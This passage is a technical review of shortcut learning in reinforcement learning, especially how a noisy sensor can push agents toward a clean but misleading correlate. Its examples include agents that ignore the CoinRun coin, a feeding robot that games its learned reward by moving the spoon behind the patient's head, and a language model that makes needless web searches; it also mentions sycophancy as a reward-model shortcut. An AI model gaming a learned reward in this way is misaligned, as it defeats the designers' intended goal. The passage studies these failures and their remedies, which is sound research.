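Ding and colleagues prove that a policy robust to changed transition probabilities can do much worse than one robust to any distribution of a variable c. In their example, only the first action matters. During training c is always 0, and one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, while the other leads to a state that gives no reward. If c is 1, these rewards are reversed. The first policy always chooses the action that was rewarded in training, so it receives no reward after the first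 step if c is 1. The second policy chooses each action with equal probability and expects half of the later rewards for either value of c. The example contains no misleading feature, so the theorem shows the benefit of hedging against changes in c but does not establish that the second policy avoids shortcuts.

### RSC-SAC

Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, does not estimate the hidden variable. It imitates the effect of changing it by recombining recorded states:

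1. The agent acts with SAC and stores its experience as usual.
2. In each training batch, the algorithm picks a share β of the recorded steps and one random number i in each state.
3. It replaces that number with the value from another state in the batch. The donor is the state that differs most in number i relative to its difference in everything else.
4. A learned model predicts the next state and reward that would follow from the altered state.
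5. SAC trains on the mixture of real and generated steps.

The model in step 4 contains a causal graph, represented as a table of zeros and ones that determines which inputs may affect each output. The algorithm learns the graph together with the rest of the model by minimising prediction error plus a penalty on the number of ones. If the entry linking colour to reward is zero, changing a cube's colour does not change the predicted reward, and the policy learns from the generated data to ignore colour.

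Ding and colleagues built eight tasks, four in a driving simulator and four with a robot arm. The states contain 12 to 110 numbers. Rewards in the table are scaled so that plain SAC without a shift gets 1. All columns except the last give rewards after the shift.

| Task | Change at test | SAC | SAC trained with Gaussian state noise | SAC trained against an adversary | RSC-SAC | RSC-SAC, no shift |
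|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic moves from day to night | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | Other car slows down instead of speeding up | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Pedestrian crosses on red | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | Trucks are fast, motorcycles slow | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | Red and green cubes swap sides | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
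| Stack | Cube and plate are on opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | Cube's side no longer matches the shape of the dirt | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | Handle is high when the door is near | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC also beat four other baselines on every shifted task. The closest baseline, which samples uncertain steps more often, scored 0.83 on Crossing.

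All parts of the algorithm contributed. On Behavior, the reward fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the graph, to 0.41 when the algorithm altered states but kept the recorded outcomes, and to 0.66 without the altered states. A simpler remedy was to penalise the weights in the first layer of SAC's networks, which helped when the misleading feature was irrelevant to the task but not when both correlated features mattered, as in Stack. RSC-SAC worked well with β between 20% and 70%, but above 80% performance fell even without a shift. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that replacing values sometimes breaks real causal links too.

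### Robustness to bounded sensor noise

Two of the baselines in the table protect against a different kind of change. In a *state-adversarial MDP*, an adversary alters what the agent observes, but only within a small distance of the true state. One baseline trains against a learned adversary of this kind, and the other adds Gaussian noise to the states. The true state still determines what happens next in this model, whereas in a state-confounded MDP the state itself changes, and the agent has to act in combinations of state features it has never encountered.

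Averaged over the eight shifted tasks, plain SAC scored 0.40, adversarial training 0.39 and training with Gaussian noise 0.31. Training for small errors therefore did not generally protect against a broken correlation, and it hurt performance on Crossing and CarType.

Ding and colleagues also tested the agents on Lift with random noise added to the states. At a standard deviation of 0.01, plain SAC scored 0.77 and RSC-SAC 0.94, both without training on noise, while an agent trained with the same noise scored 0.96. At a standard deviation of 0.1, all the agents scored between 0.39 and 0.51. RSC-SAC thus tolerates slight noise without training on it, but this test provides little evidence about learning from noisy sensors, because the agent learned its policy and graph from exact states.

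Changing the wall display's unit can easily alter its reading by more than the adversary's limit. If η rises from 2 to 3, the reading changes by the cart's distance from the centre. An adversary that can alter readings by up to 0.1 can reproduce this change only while the cart is within 10 centimetres of the centre. A limit of one metre would work over more of the track, but applying it to both instruments would make the sensor nearly useless.

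### When the learned model has a noisy cause

Step 4 of RSC-SAC depends on the arrows in the causal model, and the two-site linear example shows how sensor noise can put them in the wrong place. The table gives the mean squared error of the best prediction from each set of inputs. The predicted quantity is the cart's position, which stands in for reward.

| Inputs with an arrow to reward | No noise | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 1 |
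|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and display | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sensor only | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Display only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without noise, a penalty on arrows correctly removes the display's arrow. Once σ² exceeds 1/9, the display is a better single input than the sensor. At σ² = 1, removing the sensor's arrow adds only 0.009 to the error, while removing the display's adds 0.41. Any penalty per arrow between 0.009 and 0.9 then leaves the display as the only apparent cause of reward.

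The generated data would make this mistake worse. Suppose the algorithm takes a step where both instruments read 0.6 and replaces the display reading with 1.5. A model that uses only the display multiplies its reading by 0.6, the best compromise between the two units. It predicts the reward for a cart at 0.9 metres, whatever the sensor reads, and the policy learns to follow the display when the instruments disagree. In the tasks that Ding and colleagues built, the true cause was observed exactly and fully explained the reward, so keeping the misleading feature could not improve the model's predictions.

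### Separating correlated features

A network that learns from images may store an object's colour and size in a single internal feature if the two are correlated in the training data. When an unfamiliar combination appears, that feature takes an unfamiliar value, and the policy can fail even though it has learned what to do for that size. Forcing the learned features to be independent does not solve this, because colour and size are not independent in the training data.

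In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dunion, McInroe and colleagues require only conditional independence. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much Y reveals about X when Z is already known. Their method, CMID, minimises

I(zⁿₜ ; z⁻ⁿₜ | zⁿₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

for each of the 56 features in the representation, where zⁿ is one feature and z⁻ⁿ stands for all the others. An object's size does not change during an episode, so its size a moment ago already gives its size now, and colour has nothing to add. Full conditional independence would require the whole history of the feature and the actions, but conditioning on one previous step trained faster than conditioning on two or three.

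To estimate and reduce this quantity, the method works as follows:

1. It encodes the current and previous images.
2. For each feature, it finds the five steps in the batch with the most similar previous value and action.
3. It keeps the feature itself and takes all the others from one of these steps. This produces artificial examples in which the feature and the rest are independent given the past.
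4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real examples from artificial ones.
5. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable, while also serving the usual reinforcement learning objective.

Dunion and colleagues tested CMID on four image-based control tasks. Each task had two versions of the body that need different policies. For example, one cart was narrow with a long pole and the other was wide with a short pole. In 95% of training episodes, one version was blue and the other green. At test time, the colours were either reversed or random. The table gives returns after this change but before any further learning, averaged over five runs. SVEA, the base algorithm, already alters its training images to make the agent more robust.

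| Task | Reversed: SVEA | Reversed: best other baseline | Reversed: SVEA with CMID | Random: SVEA | Random: SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 233 | 577 | 746 | 372 | 879 |
| Walker | 461 | 543 | 794 | 652 | 815 |
| Spinning finger | 634 | 843 | 940 | 680 | 953 |
| Hopper | 686 | 624 | 826 | 527 | 816 |

CMID improved on SVEA by an average of 77% across both tests. The cart-pole results raise this figure a good deal, and the median of the eight improvements is about 52%. On the hopper, SVEA's standard error was over 170 points in both tests, so the gain there is uncertain. CMID also raised returns during training, partly because SVEA had not learned to handle the rare colour combinations. On cart-pole, CMID kept its advantage with greyscale images and when the correlation rose to 0.99, although it performed worse at that level. Training with CMID took 67% longer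 on average.

The wall display gives the agent information that its noisy sensor lacks, whereas colour in these experiments added nothing to what the body's shape provided. Noise also changes which representations CMID penalises. Suppose the cart stands still and σ² = 1. The previous sensor reading leaves the position uncertain, so the current sensor reading and the display still have a correlation of 0.58 conditional on the previous reading. With an exact sensor, the previous reading would reveal the position and this correlation would be zero. CMID therefore penalises a representation that stores the two noisy readings separately. The encoder can avoid this penalty by discarding either one, and the reinforcement learning objective favours keeping the display.

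Even perfect separation would not recover the information lost to noise. A policy that receives the two instruments as separate features still gets more reward in training by relying on the display. Separation would make it easier for a designer to find and disconnect the display's feature, but the sensor's error would remain.

### A causal graph for goal-conditioned agents

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, study agents that receive a goal, such as a target position for an object, and earn a reward for reaching it. They argue that hidden properties such as the object's shape affect both the state and the goal, and that this creates a correlation which can change at test. Their method, deconfounded state abstraction for policy learning (DSAP), uses a learned causal graph as a stand-in for the hidden properties:

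1. It fits a graph of how the state and action at one step affect the state at the next. The loss combines squared prediction error, a penalty on the size of the weights, and a term that rules out cycles.
2. An abstraction network combines the state with the graph and so filters out variables that neither affect the rest of the state nor respond to actions. The method averages its output over several sampled graphs.
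3. The policy receives the abstracted state, the graph and the goal.

The tests changed the cube in the lifting task to a sphere, increased the friction in the wiping task, and, in the stacking task, altered the blocks' shapes and colours and added a black block that the robot cannot move. These are success rates over ten runs:

| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 23.8% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
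| Best competing method | 90.1% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP without state abstraction | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

Success varied by about ten percentage points between runs, so only the lead in wiping is clearly larger than chance variation. The result with higher friction is weak evidence about shortcuts, because friction changes the physics rather than a correlation between observed features. On three further tasks, DSAP led in picking and matching, while an earlier causal method was slightly better at reaching (94.8% against 92.8%). The learned graph was 93.7% accurate in the robot tasks. A correct graph clearly helps, but DSAP with a wrong graph still did far better than SAC, so much of its advantage must come from other parts of the design.

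The proof that DSAP can identify the graph assumes that the agent observes every state variable at all times, which is not true with a noisy position sensor. The loss would then favour the display, both for the reason given in the linear example and because the display's larger numbers at the second site need smaller weights. Averaging over several graphs would not correct the error, because noise biases all of them in the same direction.

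### Causal discovery with noisy measurements

Statisticians have studied this problem outside reinforcement learning. Many methods of causal discovery look for pairs of variables that become independent once a third is known, and a noisy third variable does not screen off the other two. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* gives a formula for two effects of a common cause. If each has a correlation of ρ with the cause, and the measurement error has γ times the cause's standard deviation, the correlation that remains after controlling for the noisy measurement is

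γ²ρ² / (1 + γ² − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.8 and γ = 1 this is 0.47. The display is an extreme case because at a single site it is an exact multiple of the position. If reward is too, then ρ = 1 and the formula gives 1 for any amount of noise. Once the display is known, the sensor adds no information about reward. With enough data, a test for conditional independence would therefore link reward to the display and not to the sensor, however accurate the sensor is. Because the observation comes before the reward, the arrow would point from the display to reward.

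Methods that rely on the shape of the errors instead of independence tests can also fail. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) makes this point about both families of methods. It also shows that linear models with measurement error correspond closely to linear models with hidden variables, so one analysis covers both types of model. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) also aims to recover the graph of the true variables from their noisy measurements.

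The correction is easy if one knows how large the errors are. One subtracts their variance from the variance of the measurements and applies an ordinary discovery method. The display can even help to estimate the size of the errors. If the sensor, the display and reward all depend linearly on one hidden position, then

Cov(sensor, display) × Cov(sensor, reward) / Cov(display, reward) = Var(s)

and the rest of the sensor's variance is noise. After this correction, the two-site example gives a weight of 1 to the position and 0 to the display, the correct causal answer. At a single site, the corrected sensor and the display carry identical information, and no calculation can tell which of them will remain reliable elsewhere.

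A correct causal graph can help an agent avoid shortcuts. In the cart-pole test by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, an agent given only the causal features had a return of 500 before and after the shift. The return of an agent also given the shortcuts fell from 416 to 15. With a heavier pole, the shortcuts raised the training return from 346 to 490, but the return after the shift was 14. The causal features were exact in all these tests, whereas the cart's agent would have only its noisy sensor left.

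### Reinforcement learning tests with noisy observations

Some work on causal models in reinforcement learning includes noisy observations. In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) train CADY, a model of a robot's movements. They first train a network with all inputs and measure how much each input contributes to each prediction. They treat each contribution as the probability that the causal graph has an arrow from that input to the predicted variable. The final model samples a new graph from these probabilities for every prediction, and a planner uses the model to choose actions.

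They trained a model of a wheeled robot on simulated data without added noise, then added noise to its position estimates during navigation. These are its success rates and those of PETS, an ensemble of networks without a causal graph:

| Noise variance | First route: CADY | First route: PETS | Steep route: CADY | Steep route: PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45% | 68% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 75% | 28% | 0% |
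| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 40% | 3% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CADY was already much better than PETS without noise, so its lead under noise does not show that the graph protects against noise in particular. Moderate noise narrowed the gap on the first route, and PETS was slightly ahead at two noise levels on the steep route. Noise reduced CADY's performance by 13% less than that of PETS on a simulated robot arm, and by 1.2% less on cart-pole.

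The robot had no cleaner source of position data, so these tests could not reveal a shortcut. If training had included a noisy sensor and a display, the first network would have relied on the display, and CADY would have classified this reliance as a probable causal link. Murillo-González and colleagues note that they did not design their measure of contribution to test causality.

The causal graphs in RSC-SAC, DSAP and CADY also allow arrows only from one step to the next. This is enough when states are exact, but when observations are noisy, older ones still help predict what comes next. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies causal discovery to this problem.

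*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) addresses noise and partial observability together. Its method, CaDiff, uses a diffusion model (a network that removes noise in many small steps) to estimate the causal state from perturbed observations. The paper also derives an upper limit on the resulting error in the value function. However, if the display were among the model's inputs, training would favor reading the position from it.

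One could test this directly by training one of these methods on (s + ε, ηs′) at several noise levels, including zero, and recording the learned arrows and the return at a new η. Based on the linear example, with two training sites and a suitable penalty, the arrow to reward should start at the display instead of the sensor once the noise variance exceeds about a ninth of the position's variance.

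## Evidence from games, robots, reward models and language models

Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, has a shortcut much like the wall display. The computer-controlled opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so an agent can tell where the ball is by watching the paddle. Such a shortcut supports the noise explanation only if the agent observes the ball's position less accurately than the paddle's. Agents also take shortcuts without noise when the shortcut is easier to learn or agrees perfectly with the intended signal throughout training.

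### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle. They built agents whose decisions a person can trace. Each agent receives a list of objects with their positions, computes relations such as distances and speeds with fixed formulas, and chooses an action with a small network. A decision tree then imitates the network. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, and the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 0.99.

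To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Scores dropped to the level of random play, both for the traceable agents and for standard networks that learn from images. Maps of the pixels that influenced the image networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it could play well with the opponent visible or hidden.

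Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents preferred the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, making the paddle more reliable. If so, Pong is a natural case of a noisy cause with a clean correlate. But the traceable agents followed the paddle even though they received positions from the game's memory, where screen flicker should not matter. The image networks did see the flicker, but they received the last four frames together, so a ball missing from one frame could still be visible in another.

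A rough calculation shows how much noise the explanation requires. Suppose the correlation is exactly 0.99 and the paddle's deviations from the ball are random. Then the paddle alone is a better guide to the ball's height than the observed ball alone only if the agent's typical error in locating the ball exceeds 14% of the standard deviation of the ball's height. On a playing field about 160 pixels high, that is six or seven pixels. Nobody has measured how large an error the flicker causes.

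Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents with deliberately imperfect object detection. Each object had a 5% chance of going undetected, and its position had a random error of 3 pixels. Scores changed noticeably in only one of nine games, Kangaroo. But the errors affected all objects alike, and the researchers did not measure whether the errors changed the agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. Adding errors to the ball alone and then hiding the opponent would test the noise explanation directly.

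*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested this shortcut, in which agents use the paddle of an opponent that always tracks the ball as an extra indicator of the ball's position. The inference came from comparing such an opponent with one that tracked the ball only when the ball was approaching it and otherwise moved at random. An agent training against the second opponent could not score above 15 points after 10,000 iterations. The project did not test whether agents needed the extra indicator because the ball was hard to see.

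### The coin that agents ignore

In CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels, the character starts on the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and moving right appeared easier to learn. The coin is in plain view, so this shortcut cannot be due to sensor noise.

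The success rate alone can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the character's route. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental contact by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

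Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough. This is expected if the intended signal has no noise. In the linear example, suppose 98% of the training data come from a site with η = 1 and 2% from a site with η = 2. With an exact sensor, the best predictor puts a weight of 1 on the sensor. With σ² = 1, it puts only 0.02 on the sensor, because the shortcut is wrong in only a few cases and is otherwise much more accurate than the sensor. Rare exceptions can therefore remove a shortcut that arises from ambiguity but have little effect on one that arises from noise.

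This difference is not a reliable test by itself. In another task from Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learns to find cheese that is always in the top right corner of a maze. Placing the cheese across a larger region during training made the mouse more likely to find it elsewhere, but location still affected its route until the region was quite large. The cheese was as visible as the coin, so a shortcut can persist without any noise even when the cheese is outside the corner in many training mazes.

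Two further results suggest that the way networks learn affects which shortcuts they pick up. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although colour and shape had been equally clear and equally predictive in training. In CoinRun, the actor learned a direction as its shortcut, while the critic learned a location.

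### Auditing an agent with ReCCoVER

These shortcuts came to light because somebody hid or moved the right object. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, propose a more systematic audit, to take place before an agent goes into use:

1. Find the critical states, where the agent's estimated value is higher than in any state it could move to next. These are usually moments just before a large reward.
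2. Train one network to act with different subsets of the features, using a random mask as de Haan and colleagues did for imitation.
3. In each critical state, set one feature at a time to a new value. Keep only changes that lead to states the agent has rarely or never visited.
4. Run the original policy and the masked policies for a few steps from each altered state.
5. Report a shortcut if the original policy does much worse than a policy that ignores some of the features. If every policy fails, the altered task may simply be impossible.

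A person then examines the reported states and decides which features the agent should use there.

The audit was tested on two small tasks. In the first, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger whose description correlates with the destination. The audit examined 16 critical states, with about nine altered versions of each, and reported the four in which the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. In the second, a car approaches a traffic light behind another car that normally obeys it. The audit reported the one state in which the car ahead ran a red light. After both agents were retrained with the recommended features in those states, the audit reported nothing for either.

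Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately created the faulty agents by replacing the destination or the light's colour with random values during training, which is equivalent to sensor noise so strong that no information remains. The agents had to use the other feature, which confirms that extreme noise is enough to produce a shortcut. The experiment provides no evidence about moderate noise, or about how often noise produces shortcuts in practice.

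Gajcin and Dusparic kept the audit manageable by hand-picking only three or four subsets of features. If the cart's policy uses both instruments, overwriting the display makes a sensor-only policy look better, and overwriting the sensor does the same for a display-only policy. The audit could report both results, but a person would still have to know which instrument will change at the next site.

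### Robots that learn from similar-looking recordings

In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. Such recordings often have similar backgrounds, lighting and textures, which a policy may associate with the right action. To vary these features, they generated synthetic versions of 200 real recordings. Their video generator uses outlines from the original recording to preserve the movements, and an edited first frame to set the new appearance for all the cameras.

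Too much synthetic video can harm training, so Tong and colleagues choose the mixture beforehand. They use a pretrained network to turn the images into features, find the direction in which these vary most, and divide the size of the average along that direction by the standard deviation. They call this a signal-to-noise ratio, but the "noise" is variation between images in the dataset, not sensor error.

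| Real to synthetic data | Signal-to-noise ratio | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 100:100 | 0.217 | 56.4 |
| 100:200 | 0.164 | 60.3 |
| 100:300 | 0.010 | 36.6 |
| 100:400 | 0.059 | 53.9 |
| 100:500 | 0.145 | 41.5 |

The robustness score rises with lower prediction error in unfamiliar scenes and falls with higher error in familiar ones. The method chose equal amounts of real and synthetic data, which scored close to the best, and the ratio correctly identified the 100:300 mixture as bad. But the ratio is a weak guide across all six mixtures, since the correlation between the two columns is only 0.14, or 0.62 without the first row.

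They then tested two kinds of policy on a real two-armed robot. The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials, first after training on real data alone and then after training on the chosen mixture. The results for new backgrounds and new table textures were identical.

| Policy and task | Familiar scene | New lighting | Extra objects | New background or texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, picking up a toy | 40 → 70 | 35 → 70 | 30 → 65 | 5 → 85 |
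| π₀, folding clothes | 60 → 80 | 50 → 80 | 45 → 75 | 10 → 85 |
| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 85 |

The gains with new backgrounds are far too large to be chance. But the robot trials tested only the mixture that the rule produced, so they are evidence that varied images help, not that the rule picks the right amount. They also don't show whether the original policies used the background to select actions. If nearly all the recordings had the same background, it could not have helped to predict anything, and a new background may have disrupted the network.

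Tong and colleagues define a shortcut as a feature that is easier to learn than the object's shape and position, even if it predicts the right action less well. The cameras record the object as clearly as the table beneath it, so the results concern ease of learning and lack of variety, not observation noise.

### Reward models and the effect of four factors

When designers cannot write down a reward function, they can train a model to predict one from people's preferences. A person compares two runs of an agent, A and B, and the model assigns a total reward r to each. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

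P(person prefers B) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The agent then trains on the learned reward, including any shortcut the reward model has picked up.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested rewards learned from preferences in three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They generated the preferences from a known true reward so they could check the results against it. Rewards learned from 52,326 comparisons ranked 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly. But agents trained on those rewards succeeded in only 10% of attempts at reaching, compared with 83% for agents trained on the true reward. The corresponding success rates were 60% and 99% for feeding, and 1% and 97% for scratching.

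The feeding robot's reward model had learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. The two matched in the training runs because the spoon was always in front of the face. The agent then learned to lower the signed difference further by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The model's inputs included everything that determined the true reward, so the error came from the lack of training examples with the spoon behind the face.

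Tien and colleagues then varied four factors, including the number of distractor features, such as joint angles and velocities. Removing these features greatly improved the reaching agent, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. With them present, the reward model gave angular velocity a small positive weight. The agent folded its arm and spun so fast that even this small weight added substantially to its reward.

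The feeding agent's performance improved steadily as the reward model got larger, but only with the largest dataset. For reaching, a moderate increase in model size helped, but a further increase made performance worse than with the smallest model. On small datasets, larger models did worse. In one comparison, the larger model was closer than the smaller one to the true reward on its training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it in the situations the agent later reached (0.707 against 0.598).

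Errors in the preferences also made the agents worse, especially when distractors were present. More data increased the damage because the additional runs were similar to the existing ones, so a larger share of the comparisons were close calls that the simulated person got wrong. Reward models that ranked 99.5% of validation pairs correctly led to worse agents than models that were trained on less data and ranked 98.5% correctly.

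The last factor was partial observability. The default feeding task hides some of the variables that determine the true reward, including what happens to the food. The reward model put more weight on a joint angle and on two parts of the action that have no bearing on the reward. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. Agents with the same limited observations learned to feed the patient when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was a problem for learning the reward, not for learning the policy.

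Of the four, only partial observability resembles a noisy sensor. Hiding a variable is the extreme case of measuring it badly, and the weight moved to other features, as the regression theory predicts. Errors in the preferences affect the target instead of the inputs, so their effect is closer to the harm from memorising wrong labels. Tien and colleagues did not add varying amounts of noise to a causal feature while leaving a distractor noise-free, though their set-up would allow it.

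### Preference data with separate noise levels

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that experiment. It studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the synthetic data, each response has a hidden quality q. The core and spurious features are both noisy measurements of q in training, but the spurious features' relationship with q reverses in the adversarial test.

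The amount of noise in each group is a separate setting, which they express as a signal strength γ: the higher it is, the more exactly the group reveals q. If the errors in the two groups were independent, the best estimate of q would give them weights of

- core: γ_core² / (1 + γ_core² + γ_spu²)
- spurious: γ_spu² / (1 + γ_core² + γ_spu²)

With both strengths at 2, as in the experiments, each weight is 0.44. Raising the core strength to 4 would change the core weight to 0.76 and the spurious weight to 0.19, and measuring the core features perfectly would reduce the spurious weight to zero. In the training data the errors of the two groups are also correlated, so the spurious features also help to cancel errors in the core features. This benefit would also disappear if the core features had no noise.

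The simplest model in the paper has a single best solution, which Moya and colleagues compute almost exactly, so slow or biased learning cannot explain the model's reliance on the spurious features. This supports the noise explanation better than the Pong result does, although the shortcut is as noisy as the intended signal. Moya and colleagues kept both noise levels at 2 in every experiment, so the results do not show whether reliance grows with the noise.

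Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. A coin toss decides which response is labeled the winner, so any preference between them is a mistake that training will correct. A tie has no effect if the model already has no preference, and on average ties help most where the model's preference is strongest. Selecting ties this way doesn't require knowing the model's internal features. When the correlation was reversed, the simplest model was as accurate with 100 selected ties as with about 300 random ones.

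A second test made the spurious features uninformative instead of reversing them. Accuracy rose from 71.0% without ties to 81.1% with all 500. Accuracy in the training environment fell slightly, from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the model gave up features that helped there.

The paper's two tests with a small language model involve different kinds of shortcut. In one, the model recommends hotels. Each hotel's true value depends on price, distance, stars and a random amount that its description does not mention. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, usually track the true value, including the hidden part. They therefore contain information that the relevant details lack and that more precise prices or distances would not supply. This is the disturbance model from *Freeze then Train*, not measurement error. In the other test, the safe answer to a question is always the preferred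 one and usually contains more emojis. The text fully determines which answer is safe, so the emojis add no information and are only easier to detect. With 500 selected ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for random ties.

Real preference data contain similar shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its method penalises correlation between the reward and each known shortcut. It also requires a larger difference in reward when two answers are alike in these respects, since the shortcut cannot then explain the preference. This made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data. The noise explanation might well apply to length, because a model can measure length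 exactly but can only estimate an answer's quality. However, the experiments did not vary how hard quality was to judge.

### Needless tool calls

Yang and colleagues varied the reliability of the shortcut in their experiment on tool use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, they attached one irrelevant cue to all the questions of one type, then tested the model on new questions with and without the cue.

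A cue that resembled a label from a web index had the largest effect. After the model had seen it with factual questions in training, adding it to simple mathematics problems raised the share of problems on which the model searched the web from 0.9% to 40.1%. Cues that resembled computer code had little effect after appearing with mathematics problems in training. Yang and colleagues connect this difference with what the model had learned, as its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly improved on mathematics.

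The effect also depended on the cue's meaning. Code-like cues attached to factual questions raised the rate of needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, although the model had learned to search well. Cues that suggested a search had no clear effect when added to mathematics problems.

The cue in this test was an instruction to put the answer inside certain tags. The researchers varied the correlation by changing how many of the training questions with this cue were factual, as a share of the total with the cue. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the rate of needless searches.

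| Share of cued questions that were factual | Harder mathematics problems | Simple mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappears between 80% and 70%. Each row comes from a single training run of 30 steps, so the exact threshold could easily differ with another random start or cue.

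None of these experiments varies the noise in the intended signal. At every level of correlation, the text of a question shows whether it is about mathematics, so a policy that used the text properly would gain nothing from a cue that is right 80% of the time. Noise is therefore an unlikely cause of the shortcut. A more likely one is that a needless search often does no harm, although with the answer tags at 100%, accuracy on the simple problems was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it. A test of noise would keep the cue intact, delete a growing share of the words in each question, and check whether weaker correlations then produce the shortcut.

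Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated the needless searches by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary for the question, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5 points, half the value of a correct answer. In the web-index test, searches on simple mathematics problems with the cue fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The judge could identify unnecessary calls because the question is enough to determine which tool is appropriate. For the cart, a judge would need an accurate reading of the cart's position without relying on the display.
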